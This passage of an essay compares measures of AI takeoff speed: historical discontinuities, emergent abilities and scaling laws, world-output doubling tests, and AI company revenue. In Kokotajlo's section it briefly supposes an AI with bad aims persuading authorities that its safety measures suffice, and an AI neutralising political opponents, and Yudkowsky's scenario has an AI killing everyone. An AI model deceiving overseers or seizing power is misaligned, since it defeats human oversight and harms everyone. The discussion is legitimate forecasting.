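AI Impacts used the same reasoning against the idea that AGI might "start high", at an impressive level on a scale where there had been nothing before. The argument for this idea is that AGI would belong to an unusually novel class of things, and that if mature AGI is extraordinarily powerful, perhaps even the crudest working version would be too. AI Impacts replied that the examples of starting high it could think of were unimportant, because an important one would also have shown up as a jump on some older, broader measure. It added that humans show general intelligence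 can exist in a less than ideal form, and that it knew of no general tendency for technologies that are important when mature to make larger jumps when they begin.

The group said a counterexample would make it take the idea more seriously. Nuclear weapons come close, since they were obviously important but don't seem to have raised explosive power per dollar, which is arguably the broad measure. The transatlantic telegraph supports the group's inference, because it was important and also caused a jump in an older measure, the speed of short messages. But the group considered jumps of that kind rare.

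The method of combining narrow measures into a broad one also matters. Suppose a country has 100 military technologies, and in one year 99 of them improve by 2 per cent while the last improves a thousandfold. The ordinary average of their improvement factors is about 11, which would make military technology 11 times better. The geometric average, which multiplies the factors and takes the hundredth root, shows an improvement of only 9 per cent. One commenter suggested that by some measures the Manhattan Project was a rather small jump in military technology as a whole, despite its outsized effects. A broad metric is a good guide to importance only if it weights each part according to what that part can do.

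### Competing with people

AI Impacts also considered a payoff threshold that only a technology able to replace people could cross. People do most of the world's work, so an AI that goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better might suddenly become enormously valuable, even if no level of intelligence is special in nature.

The heating example suggests why the step may be small. Suppose a human translator costs $30 an hour and the cost of an AI that does equally good work falls from $31 to $29. Employers may all switch, and the share of translation that people do could collapse. Translators would experience a discontinuity, but customers would hardly notice, because switching saves only $1 an hour at first. The saving grows as the AI gets cheaper.

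AI Impacts instead replied that there is no single human level to cross. People vary widely in skill, and a machine will be better than a given person at some tasks long before it is better at others. The group said it would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some mental ability that matters everywhere.

But the reply assumes that a half-capable machine can take over some of the work, and that assumption fails in contests. A Go program that improves from slightly weaker than the champion to slightly stronger starts winning most of the prizes. Scientific priority and patents work similarly, since the second person to make a discovery usually gets little. When only the best performer gets the reward, small differences in ability matter a great deal, however much ordinary people vary.

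It can also fail when the parts of a job depend on one another. Suppose a research project consists of 100 equally long steps, and automating a step makes it a thousand times faster. Automating half of the steps makes the project about twice as fast, automating 90 makes it about ten times as fast, and automating 99 makes it 91 times as fast. Automating the last step makes it 1,000 times as fast. If machines learned one more step every month, automation would progress at a perfectly even rate, but the speed of research would still go up elevenfold in the final month.

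Christiano expects people to be contributing only modestly by the time they leave such a process. That would be true if skipping the remaining human steps, or doing them badly, did little harm. But in this example, the last researcher does just 1 per cent of the steps and accounts for over 90 per cent of the time. The large reward for automating that work should draw effort to it early, and developers may well succeed. But it could also be the last work left to people because extra effort had the least effect on it.

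## Compute and training loss against what systems can do

The research project with a hundred steps was hypothetical, but language models provide real data on the same problem. Researchers have measured how these models' loss and task performance change as developers add compute. Loss falls very smoothly, but performance on many tasks doesn't improve smoothly.

### How loss falls with scale

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 means a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 means a loss of 0.105. Researchers average this loss over a large amount of text. Many report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the average loss.

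Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and measured their loss on text they had not seen. Loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the compute, as long as the other two weren't holding the model back. For compute, the law is:

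loss = (constant ÷ compute)^0.05

The power law relating training loss to compute held while compute grew by eight orders of magnitude. Because the exponent is small, doubling compute lowers the loss by only about 3 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend breaking, though they expected it to flatten before the loss reached zero. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes such laws as local and empirical because different experiments give different slopes.

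People took these curves as evidence for gradual progress because scaling laws always predict that a model trained with half the compute would have only a slightly worse loss. That supports Christiano's premise that a slightly worse system comes first. But his argument also needs that system to have almost as large an effect, and loss doesn't measure effects.

### Ten tokens in a row

Suppose that a task needs ten tokens, that all of them have to be correct, and that errors are independent. Three models of increasing quality would do as follows:

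| Chance that each token is correct | Loss per token | Wrong tokens out of ten, on average | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 90% |

Most of the drop in wrong tokens comes between the first model and the second. But if only complete answers count, the first model can't do the task, the second sometimes can, and the third nearly always can.

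If the loss per token is *L* and the answer has *n* tokens, the chance of producing the whole answer is *e* to the power −*nL*. This chance rises from 10 to 90 per cent when *nL* falls from 2.3 to 0.105. Longer answers need a lower loss before the rise begins, but at any length the rise takes a 22-fold fall in loss. If the loss on a task halved with every tenfold increase in compute, the rise would take about 28,000 times as much compute, which is not very sudden. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text, it would take about 10^27 times as much.

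So all-or-nothing scoring can't by itself turn the slow fall in average loss into the jumps that researchers have reported, some of which happen within a tenfold increase in compute. The loss on those tasks must be falling much faster than the average loss, and the average could easily hide this. Suppose one token in a million in a body of text is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from guessing among ten digits to knowing the answer. Its loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to zero, but its average loss falls by about 0.000002, which is too little to see on a graph.

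### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper plots published results against training compute, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). On a set of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10^22 FLOPs. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 10^23.

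The most instructive case is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. That conclusion was wrong, because Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, later succeeded without the major design changes they had proposed.

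Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring explained the jumps. On six tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers improved with scale while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks. They also warned that the compute an ability needs isn't fixed. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models didn't, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

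In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps come mainly from scores that distort a smooth improvement in the error rate per token. They tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped when the answers were four or five digits long. But when they rescored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, the models improved smoothly.

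They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance on the original accuracy score. A short test can miss this. The first model in the ten-token table would get every question on a 100-question test wrong about nine times out of ten, and so would appear unable to do the task.

For other models they relied on BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two scores, one for an exact match and one for choosing the correct option. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two scores, since most of the jumps would appear under widely used scores anyway. Their test on LaMDA is more direct. They took multiple-choice tasks where its performance had jumped and switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities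 are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps in image recognition, where nobody had reported any, by requiring a network to classify several images correctly in a row.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, but they did not claim that language models can't have such abilities. They mentioned a hypothesis from Michaud and others under which real jumps are possible. In this hypothesis, training text may consist of many separate skills, and a task becomes possible once a model is large enough to have learned all the skills the task requires. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

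### Which score is the right one

A smoother score isn't necessarily a better measure of ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues argued that a score for multiple-choice questions should reflect whether a model can tell correct options from incorrect ones. The Brier score can improve even when a model gets no better at this. They compared two models that ignore the question and get Brier scores of 1.5 and 0.75, where lower is better. With four options, for example, a model that is always certain of the first option would score 1.5 on average, and one that gives each option a probability of one quarter would score 0.75.

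All-or-nothing scoring can also be the right measure when people need a fully correct answer. If a model fills in a ten-digit account number and gets nine digits right, the payment doesn't arrive. The last column of the table therefore matches the customer's experience, however smoothly the other columns change. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged something similar, writing that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, which may themselves have thresholds.

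Partial success has value when someone can repair the answer, such as a draft letter with one wrong word. It also has value when someone can easily check answers and try again, as a programmer can with automatic tests but a surgeon can't. The first model in the table is right once in 1,024 attempts, so 1,000 attempts give it a 62 per cent chance of at least one correct answer. The second model needs about three attempts on average and the third about 1.1. The average number of attempts needed therefore falls more than 350-fold between the first model and the second, but only 2.6-fold between the second and the third. By this measure, nearly all the progress comes by the second model, which would still seem too unreliable to most users.

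The all-or-nothing score suits only some uses of a model. A model's first useful applications will probably be ones where its work is easy to check or repair, which should make its overall usefulness rise more smoothly than its score on the hardest tasks.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about how suddenly these abilities appear, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field. Much of the newer work is on the more practical question of whether anyone can predict performance on a task from smaller models.

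The results depend heavily on how much varies between the models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed data on how task performance relates to pretraining loss (the loss from the main stage of training, on general text). A linear scaling law fitted closely in only 39 per cent of cases, and small changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law in training compute. But this law requires a constant ratio of training tokens to parameters, and developers don't usually keep their recipes fixed from one generation to the next.

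*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) covers 66 tasks. Some improve steadily with scale, some level off and some get worse, although the overall loss can follow a smooth curve. A neural network trained on earlier results predicted accuracy with an average error of 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped curve. These average errors are small, but the predictions could still be far off on a few tasks, and the argument about continuity concerns those large errors.

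Du and colleagues concluded that emergent abilities appear when the pretraining loss falls to a certain point, and that this threshold remains when abilities are scored continuously. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have, whatever their size. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports their view in a much simpler setting. Models of different sizes learned one recall skill at a loss of about 0.065 and another at a little over 0.1, and larger models reached these losses after fewer training examples. In one comparison, though, the smallest model learned the skill at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

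If thresholds like these are stable, we can use the smooth loss curve to predict when models will gain a skill, provided that somebody knows the loss at which the skill appears. Nobody knows that loss for a skill that no model has yet.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that jumps can also come from random variation between training runs. The researchers trained the same models repeatedly from different random starting points, on tasks such as multiple-choice questions and grammar. At some scales, some runs learned the skill and others didn't, with few in between. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose continuously.

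Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent, failed ones score 10, and the share of successes at four increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50 and 70 per cent. The average score rises evenly from 18 to 34, 50 and 66 per cent, but a developer who trains only one model at each size would see only scores of 10 or 90. Zhao and colleagues found the same split between high and low scores with continuous loss measures, so switching to a continuous measure doesn't remove it. The split can appear at scales well before most runs succeed, so someone who can afford many runs might get a warning, but nobody can afford many runs of the largest models.

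*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also uses continuous measures, including word length and changes in vocabulary, and reports that several of them changed abruptly at the same time. But these changes happened while a small model was training, so they don't show whether finished models of increasing size would differ abruptly.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result for forecasters in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They tested Delphi, a series of openly available models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOPs, on school mathematics. Without help, no model trained with less than about 10^22 FLOPs scored measurably above the noise, and the largest scored 25.9 per cent. They then gave the models hints, for example by showing them a worked solution with some of the words hidden. With half of the words visible,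 every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOPs upwards scored above 7 per cent. Accuracy rose smoothly with both the size of the hint and the size of the model.

They fitted a single curve to both and used it to predict accuracy without hints. They predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOPs, a thousandth of its compute. The hints for this forecast came from a stronger model that influenced the choice of each token. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

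A score that stays at zero and then rises sharply can hide steady progress that a better experiment would reveal. But the hints have to come from a known solution or a stronger model, and both may be missing for abilities beyond anything people or existing models can do. The main results also leave out families in which every model scored zero without hints, where a forecaster could most easily predict a rise that never comes.

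### Was GPT-3 continuous?

In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a post about 50 technologies, Sempere gave GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, as a possible reason to expect more discontinuity in AI than in other fields. The comments on his post show that people can agree about the facts and still disagree about whether a model was a discontinuity.

One commenter called GPT-3 almost a central example of continuous progress by measures such as perplexity. OpenAI had noticed that language models improve according to a scaling law, built a much larger model to see whether the law still held, and found that it did. Another commenter replied that the question should be settled by how far GPT-3 lowered the best perplexity anyone had achieved, and how long that took, rather than by the scaling law or the researchers' expectations. The first commenter was comparing GPT-3 with a scaling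 curve, which predicts a model's loss from its compute. The second was comparing it with the trend in the best result over time, and a model can be years ahead of that trend even if its loss is exactly what the scaling curve predicts.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. The largest earlier language model that the commenters discussed, Microsoft's Turing NLG, had 17 billion and came out four months before GPT-3. GPT-2, released a year before Turing NLG, had 1.5 billion. At the pace of growth between GPT-2 and Turing NLG, the next tenfold increase would have taken about eleven and a half months. It took four, so GPT-3 was seven or eight months early in size. This is a rough estimate from two data points, and it measures size, not quality. In another online discussion, someone plotted the best results on a standard test text and judged that GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of ordinary progress.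 Both gaps are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

Another commenter on Sempere's post thought perplexity was too narrow a measure, because any strategically significant ability could matter. A model could be on trend in perplexity and still be a discontinuity in reasoning, common sense or writing code. The commenter doubted that GPT-3 was a discontinuity, because it seemed to continue the trend of the earlier GPT models. But the point that perplexity can miss jumps in other abilities also applies to later systems.

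Critics of the gradual view object that we can learn little from the smooth measure about the things we want to forecast. In the same discussion as the one-or-two-year estimate, one of them asked at what loss a language model could break into computers, or support a business worth billions, and complained that nobody who extrapolates loss can answer. A defender replied that researchers do study how loss relates to particular tasks, and that he would be surprised to find many jumps in task scores while loss changed smoothly, though he accepted that arithmetic might be an exception. Someone else compared loss with the number of transistors on a chip, saying that nobody could have predicted the smartphone from that curve, but that it was a correct guide to how much more computing power was coming.

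The critics are right about specific abilities, at least until methods like hinting are shown to work on models that don't exist yet. The loss curve is still useful because, as the transistor comparison shows, it lets a forecaster expect surprises of roughly the usual size without knowing what they will be.

### When spending jumps

Even if loss is smooth in compute, it can jump in time when somebody suddenly spends much more. The commenters under Sempere's post imagined that the United States had been secretly running an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project for five years, and would finish it tomorrow at a cost of about $1 trillion. The largest known projects then cost about $100 million, so spending would rise 10,000-fold. With the exponent of 0.05, and if money buys compute at a constant price, the loss would be about 37 per cent lower.

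One commenter estimated the discontinuity at slightly under four years, because compute for the largest training runs had been growing so quickly, with an implied doubling time of about three and a half months. If compute had been doubling once a year instead, the same project would have been more than 13 years ahead of trend, and AI Impacts would have reported it.

The same commenter thought that such a project was infeasible and that jumps in investment are easier to model than jumps in technology. Another replied that several of the historical discontinuities AI Impacts found had come from jumps in investment, and thought that the researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast of AI progress had mostly assumed, rather than argued, that spending on AI wouldn't jump. A scaling law can't show whether spending will jump, because compute purchases depend on budgets, investors and governments.

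A jump in spending also brings abilities closer together in time. If a new ability appeared with every 5 per cent fall in loss, steady growth would produce them one by one, but the trillion-dollar project would produce about nine at once. Abilities can also arrive together under ordinary growth, to a lesser degree, because developers train a few large models, not a continuous range of sizes. The Delphi models went from nothing measurable to 26 per cent on the mathematics test within a tenfold increase in compute, so a developer that increases compute tenfold between releases could make that whole gain in one release.

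The largest possible jump of this kind shrinks as ordinary projects get more expensive. A government willing to spend $1 trillion could spend 10,000 times as much as the largest project if that project cost $100 million, but only ten times as much if it cost $100 billion. In the second case, the loss would fall by about 11 per cent.

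## World output and revenue as stand-ins

Training loss is a poor guide to AI's effects on the world. In 2018, Christiano used world output, which is much closer to those effects, as an indicator of AI's wider impact. He later also used AI companies' revenue, which falls somewhere between training loss and world output.

### The doubling test

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. He added that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one, which means growth of about 9 per cent a year before growth of about 41 per cent. An economy growing by 3 per cent a year, a third of the slowest of these rates, takes about 23 years to double.

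The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, because otherwise almost any economy that doubled in one year would meet the condition. If output grows by 3 per cent a year for three years and then doubles in the fourth, it grows 2.2-fold over the four years, but nearly all of that growth comes in the last year.

The test allows considerable acceleration. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before (8 years, 4, 2, 1), the economy passes. It fails only if doublings shrink to less than a quarter of the previous length, as in 25 years, 5, 1. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano listed the doublings of world output since the year 0. They took roughly 1,000 years, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20, and the one under way when he wrote had already lasted more than 20. The sharpest drop is from 600 years to 200, a factor of three, so the whole series passes, including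 the Industrial Revolution. He thought growth would eventually speed up again, through doublings of 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, but had little idea whether this would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. A commenter objected that published long-range projections showed growth declining until 2050.

In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts searched further back for any time when output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled in four times as many. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years but had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. It found a second, less certain case between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The records before then are so sparse that AI Impacts had to extrapolate. Output had taken about 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and a doubling needed $1.8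 billion, so an earlier doubling at that pace would have taken some 45,000 years.

A takeoff that failed the test would therefore be more abrupt, relative to its past, than anything since early farming. Christiano later said he had wanted a threshold faster than historical precedent, although he thought the agricultural revolution, sped up 10,000 times, would probably look similar.

He also worked out roughly how fast AI would have to grow for the economy to fail the test. Suppose AI can replace people at everything, so its output adds to theirs. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within one year when AI output goes from equal to human output to three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about 1 per cent of human output to 100 per cent. With ordinary human growth, that is just enough to double total output, so the economy passes. If AI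 output quadruples every year and human output grows by 3 per cent, total output rises by only about 67 per cent in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the economy fails.

People living through these two cases would hardly notice the difference, yet one counts as a slow takeoff and the other as a fast one. Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, but put nearly all of it on worlds close to the boundary.

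### Kokotajlo's case against output

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that world output is only loosely connected to what people should care about, which he takes to be the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He knew the test well, having been the corresponding author of AI Impacts' search for precedents.

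AI's abilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may depend on different abilities and follow them after different delays. Suppose AI that could transform industry arrives in 2030 and needs six years to do it, while AI that could win a political struggle arrives in 2033 and needs one. The point of no return comes in 2034 and growth takes off in 2036, although the economically useful abilities came first. If industry needed only two years, growth would take off in 2032 and everybody would have some warning. Kokotajlo doesn't claim to know which would come first, but he thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who expects the two events to coincide.

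He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first:

- **Cost.** One very capable AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction. Speeding up the whole economy probably requires AIs that are cheaper than the workers they replace.
- **Time.** New products need design, testing and factories, and they have to displace established firms. Wars and political struggles can be quicker.
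- **A lower bar.** An AI with bad aims might only have to persuade the authorities that its safety measures work and that the people asking for more are paranoid.
- **Hoarding.** In a cold war between great powers, most of the best AI research might never be for sale.

He also argues that output is a poor proxy whether the strategically important skills arrive together or separately. If they arrive together, takeoff is sudden and shows up in output only afterwards. If they arrive separately, the skills that speed up the economy could come before or after the dangerous ones.

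His historical precedent is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans. Yet world output still seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity, and growth really picked up only around 1850. Christiano once described slow takeoff as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, which would shrink the 150 years between those dates to between 18 months and 15 years.

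This precedent is weaker than it looks. By the estimates in *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling that ended in 1765 took a third as long as the one that ended in 1570, so growth had already tripled during the period of conquest, but only from about 0.12 to 0.35 per cent a year, which nobody at the time could have noticed. World output is also slow to reflect a change in one region. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's output raises its growth from 1 to 5 per cent a year, world growth rises by 0.2 percentage points. Kokotajlo told a critic in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a forum discussion of his essay, that the Industrial Revolution supported part of his case less than he had thought.

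He would rather define slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: smaller failures that people can learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread alarm, several competing projects, and a world that is already strange. He describes two scenarios in which this definition and the doubling test give different results.

In the first scenario, weaker AI systems are very profitable and everyone is alarmed years before a dangerous one exists. But new technology takes years to spread, so growth goes from 3 per cent to 300 per cent with no period near 30 per cent. This takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition but fast by the doubling test.

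In the second, a government requisitions a country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to do most people's jobs. Output later doubles over a four-year period before it doubles over a one-year period, so the test counts progress as gradual despite the takeover.

Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. Kokotajlo reports him arguing that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so each generation can affect the economy before a substantially better one replaces it. In a separate exchange, Christiano estimated about a 10 per cent chance that AI would enable a small group to take over the world before it sped up growth. He gave about a 5 per cent chance that a leader would hoard its technology and stay ahead, because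 that leader would have to outcompete rivals who were using theirs throughout the economy.

But he gave around a 50 per cent chance that AI will make influential people's beliefs worse on balance at some point before it significantly speeds up growth. He called all these numbers unreliable and made up on the spot. Even so, they suggest he thinks output would give good warning of a takeover but much less warning of damage to public reasoning.

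### Growth on trend until the end

Yudkowsky told Christiano that in his main scenario, world output grows about 5 per cent a year until an AI kills everyone, with no period of 3,000 per cent growth. He thinks world output returns to its trend even when something discontinuous happens to it, so he agrees that it will probably be smooth. This doesn't reassure him, because an AI that builds its own advanced machinery could leave the trend with nothing to push it back.

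He thinks slow adoption and the kind of regulation that delays vaccines keep output from rising. He argues that governments could already raise output enormously by opening their borders and allowing more house-building, but they don't. An AI that builds houses would run into the same laws, and flawless machine translation wouldn't let anybody emigrate. In his example, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but regulators wouldn't have approved the car until a few years after everyone had died.

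The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt provide some support for the point about adoption. They argue that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer required costly restructuring, so they may at first have reduced output and productivity.

In 2021, Christiano proposed a bet on whether the world economy would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any catastrophe. He put growth at the time at 3 to 4 per cent a year. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, but agreed that 10 per cent growth clearly due to AI would look like the beginning of what Christiano had predicted. However, Yudkowsky couldn't win the bet until the world had ended. Fast growth would be evidence for Christiano's view, but both of them expect ordinary growth for now.

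Whether Yudkowsky's ending would count as a jump in output depends on what output includes. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the output framing would probably work if someone could put a dollar value on the technologies AIs create for their own purposes after wiping out humanity. Existing statistics instead count final goods, which people consume or invest in, and treat most of what an AI system uses, such as energy and server maintenance, as a cost of producing something else.

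### Baskets and bottlenecks

Even without a catastrophe, enormous AI progress can add little to measured output. To compare output across years, statisticians adjust for the changing price of a basket of goods. Suppose a basket costs $100, half of it for things that AI can make cheaper and half for things it can't. If the first half becomes 10 times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and the same money buys 1.8 times as many baskets. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and the same money buys almost twice as many. The further thousandfold improvement adds only 10 per cent to output, and no amount of progress on the first half could double it again.

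This result depends on people buying the two halves in fixed proportions. If they keep spending half their money on each, they end up with 10,000 times as much of the first half, and an index that weights goods by spending rises much further:

| First half of the basket becomes | Rise in output, fixed proportions | Rise in output, half the money on each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times cheaper | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
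| 10,000 times cheaper | 2.0-fold | 100-fold |

Few people want 10,000 times as many letters translated, but AI developers might well want 10,000 times as much computing. So the same technical progress could pass or fail the doubling test depending on how much more people buy when goods become cheaper. Measured output also depends on how new kinds of goods are counted. The historical series in *Hyperbolic growth* comes from the economist Brad DeLong, who made one version with a bonus for new kinds of goods and one without. Christiano used the one without because he trusted it more for comparisons with the distant past. That version is closer to a measure of how much food an economy could make.

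Bottlenecks also limit production. If a house costs $400,000 to build and AI does $40,000 worth of design and paperwork for free, the same budget builds 11 per cent more houses, no matter how good the designs are. As with the research project where one human step took most of the time, AI progress can have almost no visible effect on total output until AI can do the rest of the work.

Bottlenecks can also make takeoff slower under Christiano's test. As long as people and AI need each other, they produce more together than they would separately, so AI raises output earlier than it would by replacing people. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30 per cent chance that this effect would guarantee a slow takeoff just because AI systems handle short tasks better than long ones. Another participant in the discussion thought the effect was small enough to ignore.

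These objections weaken inferences from ordinary growth much more than inferences from very fast growth. Output rises when people produce things that others buy or invest in, so a dull tool used in a million offices adds far more than an impressive demonstration. A doubling of output in four years would bring new factories, power stations and incomes on a scale that nobody could overlook, and it would be excellent evidence of the upheaval Christiano expected. But in Kokotajlo's first scenario the upheaval happens without the doubling, so people shouldn't wait for the doubling before they react.

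### Revenue from AI

The revenue of AI companies can grow a hundredfold before it makes a visible difference to world output, so it provides evidence sooner. In 2023 Christiano described the slow-takeoff view as predicting that general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in the years before explosive growth. On that view, automating the whole economy will look like a natural extension of the earlier trend. The fast-takeoff view predicts less revenue, which he guessed could be anywhere from $10 million ("ten people in a basement") to $10 trillion.

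He turned this into a rule for updating. Suppose that, on the fast view, takeoff is equally likely to come in each of the six tenfold steps in revenue between $10 million and $10 trillion. Once revenue passes $1 billion without a takeoff, two steps are ruled out, and the odds should move towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, four are ruled out and the factor is 3. Someone who began with a 30 per cent probability of fast takeoff should then be down to about 12 per cent.

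A critic who expected a fast takeoff rejected the premise because his view was about a kind of AI that didn't exist yet. It implied nothing about how much language models would earn, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. He also thought it had been obvious for decades that ordinary AI could earn more than $1 billion, since the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year. If so, revenue passing $1 billion was not evidence about takeoff speed.

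Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed implies that weaker AI won't transform the world first, so some level of revenue must count against the claim. He asked what principle would allow $1 trillion but rule out $10 trillion. The critic is right that the early steps deserve less weight than equal probabilities give them. The later steps therefore matter more, and revenue hasn't reached them yet.

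Christiano estimated in 2023 that general AI systems would earn about $1 billion that year and were on track for $10 billion within two or three years, if not faster. Revenue did grow faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue (roughly, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). The Business Times then reported a figure above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, August 2026), and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026).

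None of these figures comes from audited accounts, and the two most recent for OpenAI are hard to reconcile. Either its revenue grew by about three quarters in less than seven weeks, or the reports used different measures. Annualised revenue also exceeds actual sales over the past year when a company is growing quickly. If sales triple steadily over a year, total sales are about 60 per cent of the annualised figure at the year's end.

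If the figures are taken at face value, the two companies together earn about $135 billion a year, a little over 0.1 per cent of world output. Their revenue would have to grow about 74-fold to reach $10 trillion, the bottom of Christiano's range for the slow view. That would take about four years if it tripled annually. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, and according to the Axios figure it roughly tripled again in the first nine months of 2026.

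This is roughly the rate that separates slow from fast takeoff in the model where AI simply replaces people. However, the model requires AI output to keep growing that fast until it matches human output, and Christiano expects several things to make takeoff significantly slower than the model implies. World output hasn't doubled unusually fast. One participant in a recent online debate could see no effect of AI on it and concluded that takeoff in Christiano's sense hadn't started.

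### Why revenue and capability come apart

Revenue may not track improvements in AI, partly because of how sellers set prices. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed betting on whether revenue from Codex would grow smoothly. Yudkowsky pointed out that earnings differ from the value a product creates, and that with several competitors, earnings may hardly change when the technology improves. For example, suppose an AI does a task worth $100 to a customer at a cost of $5. A single seller might charge $80. If a rival releases an equally good model, the two may undercut each other until the price is close to $5. Total revenue then falls by more than 90 per cent, although customers get the same work done. If both models then improve until the task is worth $200, the price can stay at $5.

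Limited computing capacity can also make revenue lag behind a jump in capability, or jump when capability hasn't. Clubic reported in *'It surprised us'* (May 2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, while the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth. An 80-fold annual rate is about a threefold rise in one quarter, and a tenfold rate is less than a twofold rise. A company whose servers are full can't increase its revenue without raising prices, however good its next model is. When it opens a new data centre, its revenue may jump even though its model hasn't changed.

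Developers also hold models back. OpenAI shelved the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). A model that nobody can buy earns nothing, however capable it is. When a company releases models at long intervals, its revenue may jump because of the release schedule alone. Christiano acknowledged this in 2021, when he expected usefulness to rise smoothly except for steps whose size depends on "arbitrary decisions about when to release something".

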